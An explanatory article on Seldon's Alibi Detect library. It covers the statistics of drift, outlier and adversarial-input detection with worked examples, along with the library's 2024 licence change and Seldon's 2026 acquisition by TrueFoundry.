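# Alibi Detect: Seldon's library for detecting drift, outliers and adversarial inputs

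## What Alibi Detect is and who may use it

Alibi Detect is a Python library that checks whether the data reaching a deployed machine-learning model still resembles the data its developers built it for. It handles tables, text, images and time series. Seldon Technologies, a London company that sells software for running such models, started the library in 2019 and released it under an open-source licence until January 2024. The code is still public, but most organisations now have to pay to run new versions on live models.

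The library exists because a deployed model keeps producing answers when its inputs change. Suppose a bank uses a model to predict whether applicants will repay a loan, based on their income, debts, age and credit history. The developers measured the model's accuracy on past applications held out of training. That figure is a fair guide to the future only while new applicants resemble the old ones and repay for the same reasons. If a recession comes, the model still returns a score for every application, and nothing in the output shows that the scores have become less reliable. The bank could compare predictions with what borrowers went on to do, but a default may take two years to appear, and the bank never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. According to Seldon's *Background*, the library's introduction to the subject, operators can monitor a model's performance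 directly if they have the correct answers. Most of Alibi Detect is for operators who don't have them and must look for changes in the data instead.

### Drift, outliers and adversarial inputs

Drift is a change in the distribution of the data that a model meets after deployment. Write X for the inputs (the application form) and Y for the correct output (repaid or not). The training data came from some joint distribution P_ref(X, Y), and drift has occurred when the current distribution P(X, Y) differs from it. A joint distribution factors in two ways:

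P(X, Y) = P(Y | X) P(X) = P(X | Y) P(Y)

The names for the kinds of drift depend on which factor has moved.

Covariate shift is a change in P(X) while P(Y | X) stays the same. For example, the bank might start advertising at universities, and younger people with short credit histories begin to apply. A given applicant is as likely to repay as before, but the training data included few applicants like these, so the model may judge them badly. Label shift, which Seldon also calls prior drift, is a change in P(Y) while P(X | Y) stays the same. This happens if the share of applicants who will default goes up, but defaulters as a group have the same characteristics as before. Concept drift is a change in P(Y | X). This happens if rents rise and an income that used to be enough to carry a loan no longer is.

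One event can fit several of these descriptions. Seldon gives the example of a model that predicts pneumonia from symptoms. During an outbreak, more people have pneumonia, so P(Y) rises, but the disease causes the same symptoms as before, so P(X | Y) stays the same. A cough is now stronger evidence of pneumonia, so P(Y | X) changes too.

An operator who doesn't have the correct answers can detect some kinds of drift more easily than others. Covariate shift is visible in the inputs. For label shift, Seldon suggests using the model's predictions as a proxy. If the model suddenly predicts twice as many defaults, the true default rate may have changed. Concept drift is the hardest to detect. If the same sorts of people apply for loans and only their repayment changes, the inputs and the predictions computed from them look the same, so no test on either will detect the change.

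An outlier is a single input unlike the normal data, such as an application that gives the applicant's age as 190. An outlier can occur without drift, as when one such application arrives in a year of ordinary ones. Drift can also occur without outliers. For example, a thousand applications from students can amount to drift even if each would look normal on its own.

An adversarial input is one that somebody has deliberately altered to make the model err. The alteration is often too small for a person to notice, such as a faint change to an image's pixels. On a loan form, someone who has worked out the model's cutoff for approval might move a few pounds from one category of spending to another. Such a form need not look unusual in the way an outlier does, so the library has separate detectors for adversarial inputs.

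### Reference data, p-values and thresholds

To look for drift, an operator first needs a fixed sample of data from normal conditions, called the reference data. For the bank, it might be the applications from a year in which staff checked the model's decisions and found them sound. New applications will always differ somewhat from that sample, so the detector has to test whether they differ by more than chance would produce.

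It does this with a two-sample test, a statistical test of whether two samples come from the same distribution. The test reduces the difference between the samples to one number, the test statistic, and computes the p-value, which is the probability of getting a value at least that large if the distributions were the same. The detector reports drift when the p-value falls below a threshold the user has chosen beforehand.

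The threshold also sets the rate of false alarms. At the common setting of 0.05, an average of one unchanged batch in twenty will set off an alarm, so a bank that tests one batch a day should expect about 18 false alarms a year. A threshold of 0.01 would cut that to about four, but the detector would miss more small, real changes. A p-value of 0.03 means that data at least this unusual would turn up 3% of the time if nothing had changed. It doesn't give the probability of drift, so it does not mean there is a 97% chance that drift has happened.

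Many detectors have a component that the user trains first, such as one that compresses images before the test. Seldon advises training it on one sample and using a separate sample as reference data. If the component overfits to the reference data, the detector may flag new points as different even when they come from the same source.

Seldon's developers demonstrate the whole procedure on a toy problem. They scattered 240 reference points around two centres in a plane, (−1, −1) and (1, 1), and labelled each point by which side of a diagonal line it fell on. They trained a decision tree to predict the labels on a separate sample of the same size. Then they drew 120 new points from the same two clusters. The tree labelled 95% of them correctly, and the drift detector returned a p-value of 0.30, well above the threshold of 0.05, so it reported no drift. Next they moved one cluster to (2, −4),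 a region that contained no training data. The tree's accuracy fell to 67%, and the detector reported drift without using any correct labels. The test was easy because the cluster had moved by more than five times its standard deviation and the data had only two dimensions, whereas a photograph has many thousands.

### The common interface

In code, the bank's check would take three lines:

```python
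from alibi_detect.cd import MMDDrift

detector = MMDDrift(last_year, p_val=0.05)
result = detector.predict(this_week)
```

The first line loads a drift detector based on maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between distributions that the next section explains. The second supplies the reference data and the threshold, and the third tests a new batch. The test returns a dictionary, Python's structure for named values, with two parts. `meta` describes the detector by its name, its type and the numerical library it uses. `data` holds the result. For the toy problem before the cluster moved, it contained the verdict (`is_drift`: 0), the p-value of 0.30, the threshold of 0.05, the measured distance of 0.0024 (the test statistic) and the distance threshold of 0.0081. The two distances give the same verdict as the p-value, since a distance of 0.0081 or more would have counted as drift.

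Outlier detectors work in much the same way, except that the user trains the detector by calling `fit` on normal data before calling `predict`. Here, though, the threshold is a cut-off on an outlier score whose scale depends on the method, so a threshold of 0.1 does not mean that one normal input in ten will raise an alarm. The details of the output vary a little between methods, but Seldon describes the arrangement of metadata, scores, thresholds and verdicts as common to the library. A team can therefore replace one detector with another and leave most of the surrounding code unchanged.

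The detectors sit in three modules, one for each family:

| Family | Module | What it judges | What counts as a detection | Methods listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | `cd` | A batch of inputs, or a stream | The data no longer follow the reference distribution | 13 |
| Outlier | `od` | Single inputs, or points in a time series | The input is unlike the normal data | 10 |
| Adversarial | `ad` | Single inputs | Somebody has probably altered the input to mislead the model | 2 |

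### Authors and releases

The code repository was created on 7 October 2019, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects. The citation Seldon asks researchers to use lists seven authors: Arnaud Van Looveren, Janis Klaise, Giovanni Vacanti, Oliver Cobb, Ashley Scillitoe, Robert Samoilescu and Alex Athorne.

The first version of Alibi Detect, 0.1.0, which Seldon released on 19 November 2019, had five outlier detectors and one adversarial detector but no drift detection, which is now the largest part of the library. The first two drift detectors arrived in April 2020. Most of the others followed in 2021, including the first online detectors, which check for drift with each new data point instead of once per batch. In March 2022 Seldon added the last new detection method, a detector from a paper by Cobb and Van Looveren that can account for expected changes in context. Later releases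 made some detectors faster, let users save and reload more of them, and kept the library working with new versions of Python and of the packages it depends on.

### The licence

Seldon released Alibi Detect under the Apache License 2.0, a permissive open-source licence that allows commercial use, up to and including version 0.11.4 in July 2023. On 22 January 2024 it released version 0.11.5 under the Business Source License 1.1, which the database company MariaDB created. Seldon (2024) explained that the value of its projects was "no longer commensurate with the licensing and pricing model", and that it wanted more control over how others commercialised them and less risk of others profiting from its work. It also called the move a re-commitment to "open core", a business model in which a free base product supports paid ones. That description is generous, because the move took four products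 out of open source and left only the model server MLServer as the free base. Seldon does say plainly in its *Licensing FAQs* that it no longer refers to Alibi Detect as open source, and it describes the licence as "source-available".

Under the new terms, anyone may copy, change and redistribute the code, and may run it free of charge outside production. Seldon counts a model as in production if it runs anywhere other than a pre-production environment such as development, testing or staging. The bank in the example could evaluate detectors on old applications for a year without owing anything, but would need a commercial licence as soon as it used one on live applications. Non-profit educational institutions, but not other charities, may also use the library in production, provided that they do not commercialise it or build it into anything they offer for sale.

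For everyone else, Seldon listed a price of £15,000 a year in 2024, which covered production use of Alibi Detect and its sister library Alibi Explain, a set of tools for explaining model predictions. Paying customers need a separate agreement to include the library in products they sell to others. Anyone who modifies the code has to pass the result on under the same licence.

These restrictions expire four years after each version's release, when that version passes to the Apache licence. Version 0.11.5 becomes open source on 22 January 2028, 0.12.0 in April 2028 and 0.13.0 in December 2029. The change is automatic because the licensor grants the later rights in advance in the text of the licence, which Seldon's *License* page reproduces for another of the company's products.

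Releases up to 0.11.4 remain under the Apache licence, which grants perpetual and irrevocable rights, so companies can still run them on live models for free. Seldon's FAQs include a question about what the licence change means for earlier users, but the answer is still Latin placeholder text. Seldon has added no detection method since 2022, so 0.11.4 has every method in the current version. However, it lacks the fixes from later releases, and Seldon tested it on nothing newer than Python 3.11.

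Few people seem to take this route. By the end of November 2026, *alibi-detect* had 3.9 million downloads from Python's public package index, according to pepy.tech. Over the preceding quarter, the three releases under the new licence made up about 94% of downloads, with 0.11.5 alone at 54%, while 0.11.4 made up 0.4%. These figures include automated downloads by software-testing systems and don't distinguish trials from live models, so they are a poor guide to how many users pay.

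### After the sale of Seldon

Seldon published the current version, 0.13.0, on 11 December 2025, and pepy.tech still listed it as the latest at the end of November 2026. In the release notes, Seldon (2025) lists the main additions as support for Python 3.12 and for newer versions of the numerical library TensorFlow, along with fixes to two outlier detectors.

Six months later, on 24 June 2026, TrueFoundry, a company that sells software for deploying and governing AI systems, announced that it had acquired Seldon. SiliconANGLE's trade-press article *TrueFoundry acquires MLOps pioneer Seldon AI to accelerate enterprise agentic AI* (2026) describes the purchase of Seldon Technologies Ltd. itself, at an undisclosed price. A month later, TrueFoundry's chief executive described the deal more narrowly. Bajaj (2026) wrote in *TrueFoundry + Seldon* that the company had acquired "Seldon's business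 and customers", and that those customers would receive support while they moved to TrueFoundry's platform.

The difference in wording matters to anyone who wants a production licence, because the licensor is Seldon Technologies Limited. If TrueFoundry bought that company, the licensor is the same but has a new owner. If it bought only the business and the customers, the copyright in Alibi Detect may or may not have been included. The company register does not show which happened. Endole's *Seldon Technologies Limited* page, which draws on UK company records, listed the firm as active in October 2025, but that was before the sale.

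In a technical post published on the day of the announcement, TrueFoundry (2026) listed Alibi Detect among what Seldon brings and promised that its own deployment product would gain drift and outlier detection. Bajaj and SiliconANGLE don't mention the library. The post suggests that the methods will continue inside a commercial platform, but it is unclear who will fix bugs in the public library or whether there will be a version after 0.13.0. Seldon's online documentation still included the library in November 2026, but a company that wants to run the current release on live models would do well to ask TrueFoundry first who is entitled to sell it a licence.

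## How it tests a batch of data for drift

Alibi Detect's offline detectors use a two-sample test to compare one batch of data at a time with the reference data. Such tests work best when each data point consists of a few numbers. The bank's application form might have a dozen, but a colour image of only 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072, and an email has no fixed set of numbers. For images and text, users therefore first run a preprocessing step that reduces each input to a short list of numbers.

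Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) set out this two-step method in *Failing Loudly* and measured which combinations of reduction and test detected the most drift. Seldon built the two reductions that did best into the library.

### Reducing images and text to a few numbers

One way to reduce the data is with an untrained autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it. The detector uses only the encoder, the half that compresses, and leaves its weights random. In an example from Seldon's *Maximum Mean Discrepancy*, such an encoder turns each 3,072-number image into 32 numbers. Random weights are good enough because the same encoder processes both samples, so if its outputs differ by more than chance, the inputs must differ too. This reduction mainly reveals covariate shift.

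The other uses the monitored classifier. A classifier with ten classes produces ten probabilities (its softmax outputs) for each image, and the detector tests those. This mainly detects label shift, for which the predictions serve as a proxy, and hardly detects changes that don't affect the predictions.

For text, the library can use a pretrained language model to compute embeddings, lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. Tests on embeddings reveal changes in what people are writing about. Seldon points out that this isn't strictly a test of the inputs, because the embeddings also depend on how the language model was trained.

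An operator can run several reductions side by side to narrow down what has changed. Seldon also suggests adapting the library's adversarial detector to detect drift that lowers a classifier's accuracy. Every reduction discards information, though, so two different distributions can look identical afterwards. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledged this and thought it unlikely to happen by accident, but they offered no defence against somebody who causes it deliberately.

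Their 2018 experiments used two sets of small images, the handwritten digits of MNIST and the photographs of CIFAR-10. They made changes such as adding noise, rotating images and removing examples of one class, then tested for drift at the 0.05 level. With 100 new images, separate tests on each softmax output detected 47% of the shifts, compared with 36% for tests on the raw pixels. With 10,000 images, the figures were 79% and 72%. When a single test covered all the numbers together, the random encoder did best, detecting 43% of the shifts with 100 images, compared with 35% for the softmax outputs and 28% for raw pixels. All the shifts were artificial, and the experiments did not include text, so the ranking may not carry over to other data.

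### Testing each feature separately

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (K–S) detector tests one feature at a time, where a feature is a single number in the list, such as an applicant's income or one output of the encoder. For every value z, the test takes the share of reference points at or below z, F_ref(z), and the share of new points at or below z, F_new(z). The test statistic is the largest gap between these two cumulative distributions:

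D = max over z of |F_ref(z) − F_new(z)|

Suppose 40% of last year's applicants earned £25,000 or less, compared with 55% of this week's, and the gap is no wider at any other income. Then D, the largest gap, is 0.15. With 1,000 reference applications and 100 new ones, the p-value is about 0.03. With 50 new ones, it is about 0.23, so the same gap could easily be due to chance. For categories with no natural order, such as type of employment, the library has a chi-squared detector that compares counts instead.

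Testing many features raises the chance of a false alarm. If a detector ran 32 independent tests at the 0.05 level on unchanged data, it would have an 81% chance of at least one false alarm. The Bonferroni correction, one of two that the K–S detector offers, divides the threshold by the number of features. With 32 features, the detector then reports drift only if at least one feature has a p-value below 0.05/32, or about 0.0016. This keeps the chance of any false alarm to at most 5%, whether or not the features are independent.

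The false-discovery-rate correction is less strict, because it limits the expected share of false positives among the features that the detector flags. The usual procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05 × 1/32, the next with 0.05 × 2/32, and so on. If eight features each had a p-value of 0.01, the detector would report drift with this correction but not with Bonferroni, because the eighth p-value only has to be below 0.0125. The correction therefore suits drift that affects many features slightly. Users can also ask for a result for each feature, which shows where the change lies, but those results are not corrected for multiple testing.

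Testing each feature separately misses any change that lies only in how features vary together. Suppose the bank's high earners had large debts and its low earners small ones last year, and this year the reverse is true. If the overall spreads of incomes and debts are unchanged, the K–S tests will find no drift, even though the bank's customers are now very different. *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2025) shows that many common detectors have similar blind spots, including some for changes that repeat in step with the batches.

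### Maximum mean discrepancy

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole data points, so it can detect the change in the bank's customers. The user does not need to define a distance between distributions, only a kernel, a function k that scores how similar two points are. If x and x′ are independent draws from the reference distribution P, and y and y′ from the new distribution Q, then

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2 E[k(x, y)]

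where E denotes an average over all such draws. If the distributions are the same, points are as similar across the samples as within them, and the terms cancel. With a suitable kernel, such as the Gaussian one that the library uses by default, MMD² is zero only when the distributions are identical.

The detector has only samples, m reference points and n new ones, so it estimates MMD² by

1/(m(m−1)) Σ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + 1/(n(n−1)) Σ k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − 2/(mn) Σ k(xᵢ, yⱼ)

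The first two sums leave out each point's similarity to itself, which is always 1 and would inflate the result. The estimate is therefore unbiased, meaning correct on average.

For example, suppose the reference points are 0 and 1, the new points are 3 and 4, and the kernel is exp(−d²/2), a Gaussian of width 1, where d is the distance between two points. The points within each sample are 1 apart, so each of the first two terms is exp(−0.5) = 0.607. The distances between the samples are 3, 4, 2 and 3, which give similarities of 0.011, 0.0003, 0.135 and 0.011, with an average of 0.039. The estimate is 0.607 + 0.607 − 2 × 0.039, or about 1.13.

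To find out whether 1.13 is large, the detector runs a permutation test. It pools the points, splits them at random into two groups of the original sizes, recomputes the distance and repeats. The p-value is the share of random splits that give a distance at least as large as the real one. Four points can be split into two pairs in only three ways. Pairing 0 with 3 and 1 with 4 gives −0.65, and pairing 0 with 4 and 1 with 3 gives −0.48 (an unbiased estimate can be negative). The real split has the largest distance of the three, so its p-value is 1/3. That is the lowest possible for samples of this size, and it is too high to be significant. Two samples of equal size would need at least four points each to get a p-value below 0.05.

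By default the library runs 100 shuffles, according to Seldon, so its p-values are somewhat noisy. For the toy problem before the cluster moved, Seldon's *A simple drift detection example* reported a p-value of 0.24, and another version of the documentation gave 0.30 for the same measured distance. The verdict is no drift either way, but near the threshold, a p-value that should be 0.05 could easily come out at 0.03 or 0.07. Operators who care about such cases can reduce the noise by running more shuffles.

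Kernel width also matters. A tiny width makes every point look unlike every other, and a huge one makes them all look alike. The library usually defaults to the median distance between points, but that one width still has to serve the whole dataset. The number of comparisons also grows with the square of the number of points, so Rabanser and colleagues stopped their MMD tests at 1,000 new images. They were surprised that separate K–S tests did about as well as MMD overall, despite the Bonferroni correction.

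### Training a kernel or a classifier

A Gaussian kernel measures similarity the same way everywhere, which is a drawback when the important differences are subtle or vary across the data. *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2020) describes a method that trains a neural network to supply the kernel instead. The method splits both samples into a training part and a test part, then adjusts the network on the training part to maximise MMD²/σ, where σ measures how much the estimate of MMD² varies from sample to sample when the distributions differ. For large samples, a higher ratio means higher power, the probability of detecting a real difference. The method then runs an ordinary permutation test on the test part. Without the split, the network could pick up accidental differences between the samples, and these would count as evidence in the test.

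The classifier detector uses the same split but tests for drift more directly, by checking whether a model can learn to tell old data from new. In *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016) labelled reference points 0 and new points 1, trained a classifier on some of them and measured its accuracy on the rest. If the samples are of equal size and nothing has changed, the classifier has a 50% chance of labelling each held-out point correctly. The probability of getting at least 118 of 200 right by chance is about 0.007. This is the one-sided p-value for a score of 118, and the detector would report drift. The library can count correct answers like this, but by default it compares the classifier's predicted probabilities for the two samples.

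The learned-kernel and classifier detectors both train on data that a plain MMD test would use for the test itself. By default, each trains on 75% of the data and tests on the other 25%. According to a formula from Lopez-Paz and Oquab, if a classifier's true accuracy is 59%, a test on 200 held-out points will detect drift about 82% of the time, but a test on 50 points only about 35% of the time. Training on less data leaves more for the test but may produce a worse classifier. Rabanser and colleagues also found that their classifier test did worse with less data. It detected only 21% of shifts with 100 new images, less than half the rate of the best K–S test, and 67% with 10,000.

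Given enough data, the learned kernel is often more powerful than the classifier. Liu and colleagues proved that testing a classifier's accuracy is equivalent to an MMD test with a very crude kernel, which records only the class that the classifier chose. This kernel treats a near-certain answer the same as a toss-up, which adds noise. They also compared CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-10.1, a set of images that other researchers collected later to imitate the CIFAR-10 test set. They trained on 1,000 images from each and tested on 1,031. At the 0.05 significance level, the learned kernel detected a difference 74% of the time, compared with 45% for the classifier's accuracy, 53% for its scores, and 32% for a Gaussian kernel with an optimised width. On two of their four other datasets, the learned kernel was not significantly better than the classifier's scores.

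Liu and colleagues found that the learned kernel and the classifier had nearly the same total running time, although the time for the kernel's permutation test grows faster with the number of test points. By default the library trains a new kernel or classifier for every batch, so either method takes more computation than K–S or plain MMD. The classifier is more flexible because it can be almost any model, including a random forest for the bank's tables, whereas Seldon's *Learned Kernel* requires a differentiable TensorFlow or PyTorch module. The classifier's result is also easier to explain to a colleague. An analyst can say that a model distinguishes this week's applications from last year's 59% of the time, and can show the ones it rates most distinctive.

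### Expected changes and visible differences

Sometimes an operator expects the data to change in one respect and wants alarms only for other changes. *Context-Aware Drift Detection* (Cobb and Van Looveren, 2022) gives the example of a model that processes images of animals by day and by night. The reference data cover both, so an ordinary test would report drift every night. The context-aware detector should accept a night-time batch that contains only wolves and owls, but report a daytime batch with owls in it. The user supplies a context for each image, such as the time of day. The detector sets aside some of the new batch's contexts, computes an MMD for each that gives little weight to images with dissimilar contexts, and averages the results. Shuffling images freely between the reference data and the new batch would mix day with night. The detector therefore estimates from the context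 alone how likely each image is to belong to the new batch, and reassigns images with those probabilities, so that a shuffled night-time batch still consists mostly of night-time images.

In a simulation with 1,000 points per sample, Cobb and Van Looveren halved the spread of the contexts and changed nothing else. Ordinary MMD gave a false alarm at the 0.05 level in at least 95 of 100 runs, while the context-aware detector's p-values were consistent with no drift. They also tested both detectors on ImageNet photographs, using the predictions of a six-class model as the context. When they changed the kinds of images within one class, the context-aware detector scored 0.95 and ordinary MMD scored 0.65 with 1,024 images, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With 128 images, both were close to chance. When they changed all six classes, both scored 1.00 with 1,024 images. The context-aware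 detector does not flag changes in context even when they do harm, so if the animal model works badly in the dark, the model will make more mistakes at night without setting off an alarm.

Spot-the-diff is a classifier detector that also shows the user what has changed. During training it learns one or more example points, and it classifies each input by its similarity to them. If an example's coefficient is positive, inputs similar to it are more likely to come from the new batch, and if it is negative, from the reference data. The detector stores each example as a difference from the average reference point, so with images a user can view the difference as a picture. The approach draws on the earlier mean-embedding test, which Lopez-Paz and Oquab described as the only kernel test that offered a way to interpret how two samples differ. The classifier's simple form makes it easy to interpret,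 but it may miss drift that a less restricted network would find.

### Drift that does no harm

A positive result from any of these detectors is evidence only that the data have changed, and the model may still be as accurate as before. Rabanser and colleagues took photographs of 100 objects and used angles from 0° to 175° as reference data and angles from 180° to 355° as new data. Their tests reported drift, but the classifier did no worse. They also found drift between MNIST's own training and test sets, which researchers generally treat as samples from one source. The sixes in the two sets differed (p = 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰), with those in the training set leaning slightly to the right, but this was also harmless. Larger samples allow a test to detect smaller differences, including ones that don't matter.

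Other drift is ruinous. In a CIFAR-10 example from Alibi Detect's documentation, a model labels 92.8% of the original test images correctly. Seldon applied four kinds of corruption to all of the images, each at the highest of five severity levels:

| Images | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original | 92.8% |
| Brighter | 89.1% |
| Motion blur | 63.4% |
| Pixelated | 36.7% |
| Random noise | 22.1% |

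All four corruptions are drift, but an operator could probably tolerate the brighter images. The p-value cannot rank the corruptions by harm, because with enough images a good test would return a value near zero for all four.

To judge the harm, Rabanser and colleagues suggest having a person label the inputs that a classifier most confidently identifies as new, then checking the monitored model's answers against those labels. In their experiments, this required labels for 0.1% to 1% of the images. Because these inputs are the most unusual in the batch, the model may be less accurate on them than on the batch as a whole. The method suits photographs, which a person can label in seconds, but it would not help the bank, because nobody yet knows which of this week's applicants will repay.

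## How it finds outliers and adversarial inputs

A drift test can overlook a single strange input, such as a loan application that gives an age of 190. Alibi Detect's outlier and adversarial detectors therefore score each input separately and flag it if the score is above a threshold. The methods compute the score in very different ways, but someone has to set the threshold for each.

### Choosing a threshold

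Outlier scores have no common scale, so a good threshold is hard to guess. The thresholds in Seldon's examples include 0.0017 for photographs and 1.74 for network traffic. The library's `infer_threshold` method sets the threshold from data. The user supplies a batch of inputs and states what percentage are normal. According to Seldon's *Source code for alibi_detect.od.isolationforest*, the method then scores the batch and takes that percentile of the scores as the threshold.

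However, the user has to know the percentage of normal data already. Suppose the bank supplies 1,000 past applications and states that 95% are normal. The threshold will fall just below the 50 highest scores, however many applications are really outliers. If only ten are, at least 40 normal applications will score above the threshold, and if 100 are, the detector will miss at least half of them. Somebody would have to check a sample by hand to find the true percentage, and the sample would have to be large if outliers are rare.

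Alibi Detect's documentation example *VAE outlier detection on KDD Cup ‘99 dataset* mentions an alternative, in which the user supplies only normal data, sets the percentage at, say, 99, and adds a small margin to the resulting threshold. Without the margin, this amounts to a p-value threshold of 0.01, since about 1% of normal inputs would score higher. The bank could then expect at most about ten false alarms per thousand ordinary applications, but it still wouldn't know how many outliers it was missing.

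### Isolation forest

Isolation forest, which Liu, Ting and Zhou introduced in 2008, finds outliers by splitting the data at random, which tends to isolate unusual points sooner than ordinary ones. Alibi Detect uses the implementation in scikit-learn, a general machine-learning library for Python. By default it builds 100 trees, each from a random sample of up to 256 training points. At each step it picks a random feature and splits the current group at a random value between that feature's minimum and maximum in the group. It stops when every point is alone or the tree is eight levels deep.

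Suppose one of these samples contains the application with an age of 190, and all the other applicants in it are between 18 and 80. If the first split is on age, it falls at a random point between 18 and 190, so it has a 64% chance of landing above 80 and immediately isolating that application. A 40-year-old with a typical income has many close neighbours, so isolating their application takes many more splits.

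The path length h(x) is the number of splits between the top of the tree and the point x. If the depth limit leaves several points together, the algorithm adds an estimate of the splits it would still have needed. The original score is

s(x) = 2^(−E[h(x)] / c(n))

where E[h(x)] is the average path length over all the trees and n is the sample size. The term c(n) is the average path length to expect in a random tree of n points, which *A Meta-level Analysis of Online Anomaly Detectors* (2022) gives as

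c(n) = 2(ln(n − 1) + 0.5772) − 2(n − 1)/n

For n = 256, c is about 10.2. A point with an average path of 4 scores 0.76, and one with an average path of 10.2 scores 0.5. Scores close to 1 indicate outliers, and scores well below 0.5 indicate normal points.

Alibi Detect reports s − 0.5 instead of the original score s, so 0.76 becomes 0.26 and 0.5 becomes 0. According to scikit-learn's *IsolationForest*, scikit-learn reverses the sign of the score and then adds 0.5, which makes outliers negative. Alibi Detect reverses the sign again. In a network-intrusion example from Alibi Detect's documentation, `infer_threshold` returned 0.0797, or about 0.58 on the original scale. With samples of 256, that threshold flags any connection that the trees isolate in fewer than about eight splits on average.

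Seldon recommends the method for tables with a low to medium number of features. Each split uses only one feature, chosen at random, so the trees may miss the unusual one. If a loan form has a dozen features, a path of eight splits has about a 50% chance of using age at least once, so about half of 100 trees would be expected to use it. A small colour photograph has 3,072 values, and the chance that any of 100 such paths uses a particular one is only about 23%. A single pixel value is also seldom unusual on its own.

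If the forest is trained only on normal data and nobody in that data is over 80, no split can fall above 80, so an age of 190 gets the same score as an age of 81. A bank can add a simple range check to catch impossible values. *RIFT*, a paper from October 2026, mentions later variants that draw the splits differently or update the forest as data arrive, but Alibi Detect offers only the standard version.

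### Autoencoders

For images and more complicated tables, the library has detectors that use an autoencoder, in which an encoder compresses the input into a short code and a decoder rebuilds the input from that code. Unlike the random encoder that prepares data for drift tests, the autoencoder must be trained, and the user does this with normal data only. It learns to rebuild the kind of data it was trained on, so a large difference between an input and its reconstruction suggests that the input is unfamiliar.

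A variational autoencoder (VAE) adds randomness to the code. Its encoder produces a mean and a spread for each number in the code, and the network draws a code at random from the resulting distribution for the decoder. During training, a penalty keeps these distributions close to a standard bell curve, so that similar codes produce similar outputs.

To score an input, the VAE detector draws ten codes by default and rebuilds the input from each. Seldon's *Source code for alibi_detect.od.vae* shows that the detector squares the error for each feature, averages it over the ten reconstructions to get a score per feature, and then averages those scores to get one for the whole input. In a photograph, the feature scores show which pixels look wrong, and on a loan form they could point to the age field.

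That average can hide a small defect. A patch of 4 by 4 pixels covers 1.6% of a 32-by-32 photograph. If the squared error is 0.1 inside the patch and 0.001 elsewhere, the photograph scores 0.0025. The setting `outlier_perc` makes the detector average only the features with the largest errors, and at 20% the same photograph scores 0.0087. The user has to infer the threshold with the same setting, since normal photographs also score higher on their worst 20%.

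Seldon's network-intrusion example uses data from a 1999 contest, with connections from a simulated US Air Force network. Seldon trained a VAE on 400,000 normal connections, using 18 of the 41 features. It used a batch of 1,000 connections, exactly 5% of them attacks, to set the threshold at 1.74, then tested the detector on another 1,000, of which 100 were attacks. The F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that were correct, was 0.9754. That corresponds to catching 99 of the 100 attacks and raising four false alarms among the 900 normal connections.

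The result is good, but the test conditions made it easier to achieve. Seldon had labels for every connection, so it could train on purely normal data and give `infer_threshold` the correct percentage. Attacks were also common. If only one connection in 10,000 were an attack, the same false-alarm rate would produce about 44 false alarms for every attack.

The documentation has less information about accuracy on CIFAR-10 photographs. In *AE outlier detection on CIFAR10*, Seldon covered parts of 50 photographs with random noise, in patches from 2 by 2 to 20 by 20 pixels, and plotted the scores from a plain autoencoder. It did not calculate how many of the damaged photographs the detector would catch. The example also shows how hard it is to guess a threshold. Seldon started with 0.015, but when it assumed that 1% of 500 training photographs were outliers, `infer_threshold` returned 0.0017,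 almost nine times lower.

The main weakness of these detectors is that a network may rebuild outliers well. The autoencoder in the CIFAR-10 example compresses 3,072 numbers into 1,024, which may be enough to reproduce pictures unlike any it was trained on. A shorter code would make that harder, but the network would also rebuild normal pictures less accurately. Plain pictures are a particular problem because they contain little detail and are easy to rebuild. *Robust outlier detection by de-biasing VAE likelihoods* (2021) describes a related fault, in which an image's brightness and contrast distort the probability that a VAE assigns to it. Alibi Detect uses squared error instead of that probability, but the two are closely linked, so its scores may well have a similar bias.

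VAE scores can also change from one run to the next. In March 2024, a user reported in GitHub issue 885 that a saved VAE gave a different score each time for the same image. Random sampling is enough to cause this. Each call reconstructs the image from ten newly drawn codes, so the average error varies slightly, and an image near the threshold may be classed as an outlier on one call and normal on the next. Drawing 100 codes instead of ten would cut the variation to about a third but take ten times as much computation. The plain autoencoder does not have this problem because it uses no random sampling.

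### Detectors for other kinds of data

The remaining outlier detectors suit narrower cases. The Mahalanobis detector measures how far a row of a table lies from the average, allowing for each feature's spread and correlations between features. It updates itself as rows arrive and works best when normal data form a single cluster. If they form several, the two mixture-model detectors (AEGMM and VAEGMM) may do better, because they combine an autoencoder with a model of the clusters. The likelihood-ratio detector is for images and sequences, where a model's estimate of how probable an input is can be badly misleading. For example, models trained on CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles may rate photographs of house numbers as more probable than CIFAR-10 itself. The detector corrects for this by comparing the estimates of two models, one of which has learned mostly background. For time series, Spectral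 Residual checks a single series for sudden deviations as it arrives, and Prophet suits a single series with trends and seasons. Seq2Seq can rebuild several series together, such as readings from all the sensors on one machine.

### The adversarial autoencoder

An ordinary autoencoder is a poor defence against adversarial inputs. The attacker's change is tiny, so the reconstruction error stays small, and an accurate reconstruction may preserve the change that misleads the classifier. *Adversarial Detection and Correction by Matching Prediction Distributions* (Vacanti and Van Looveren, 2020) proposed training the autoencoder so that the classifier makes the same prediction for an input and its reconstruction, even if the two look different. This method became Alibi Detect's main adversarial detector.

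The measure of agreement is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If P and Q are two lists of class probabilities, then

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(i) ln(P(i) / Q(i))

This is zero when the lists are identical and grows as they diverge. M(x) is the classifier's probabilities for input x, and AE(x) is the autoencoder's reconstruction of x. Training adjusts the autoencoder to minimise D(M(x) ‖ M(AE(x))) on normal inputs and leaves the classifier unchanged. It requires no correct labels or examples of attacks. After training, the same divergence is the adversarial score.

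Suppose a classifier gives a photograph a 90% probability of being a cat and 10% of being a dog, and gives the reconstruction 88% and 12%. The score is about 0.002. Somebody then alters the photograph so that the classifier gives it 10% for cat and 90% for dog, but still gives the reconstruction 80% for cat. The score rises to about 1.15. The detector flags the photograph and can also correct the prediction by returning the classifier's answer for the reconstruction, "cat".

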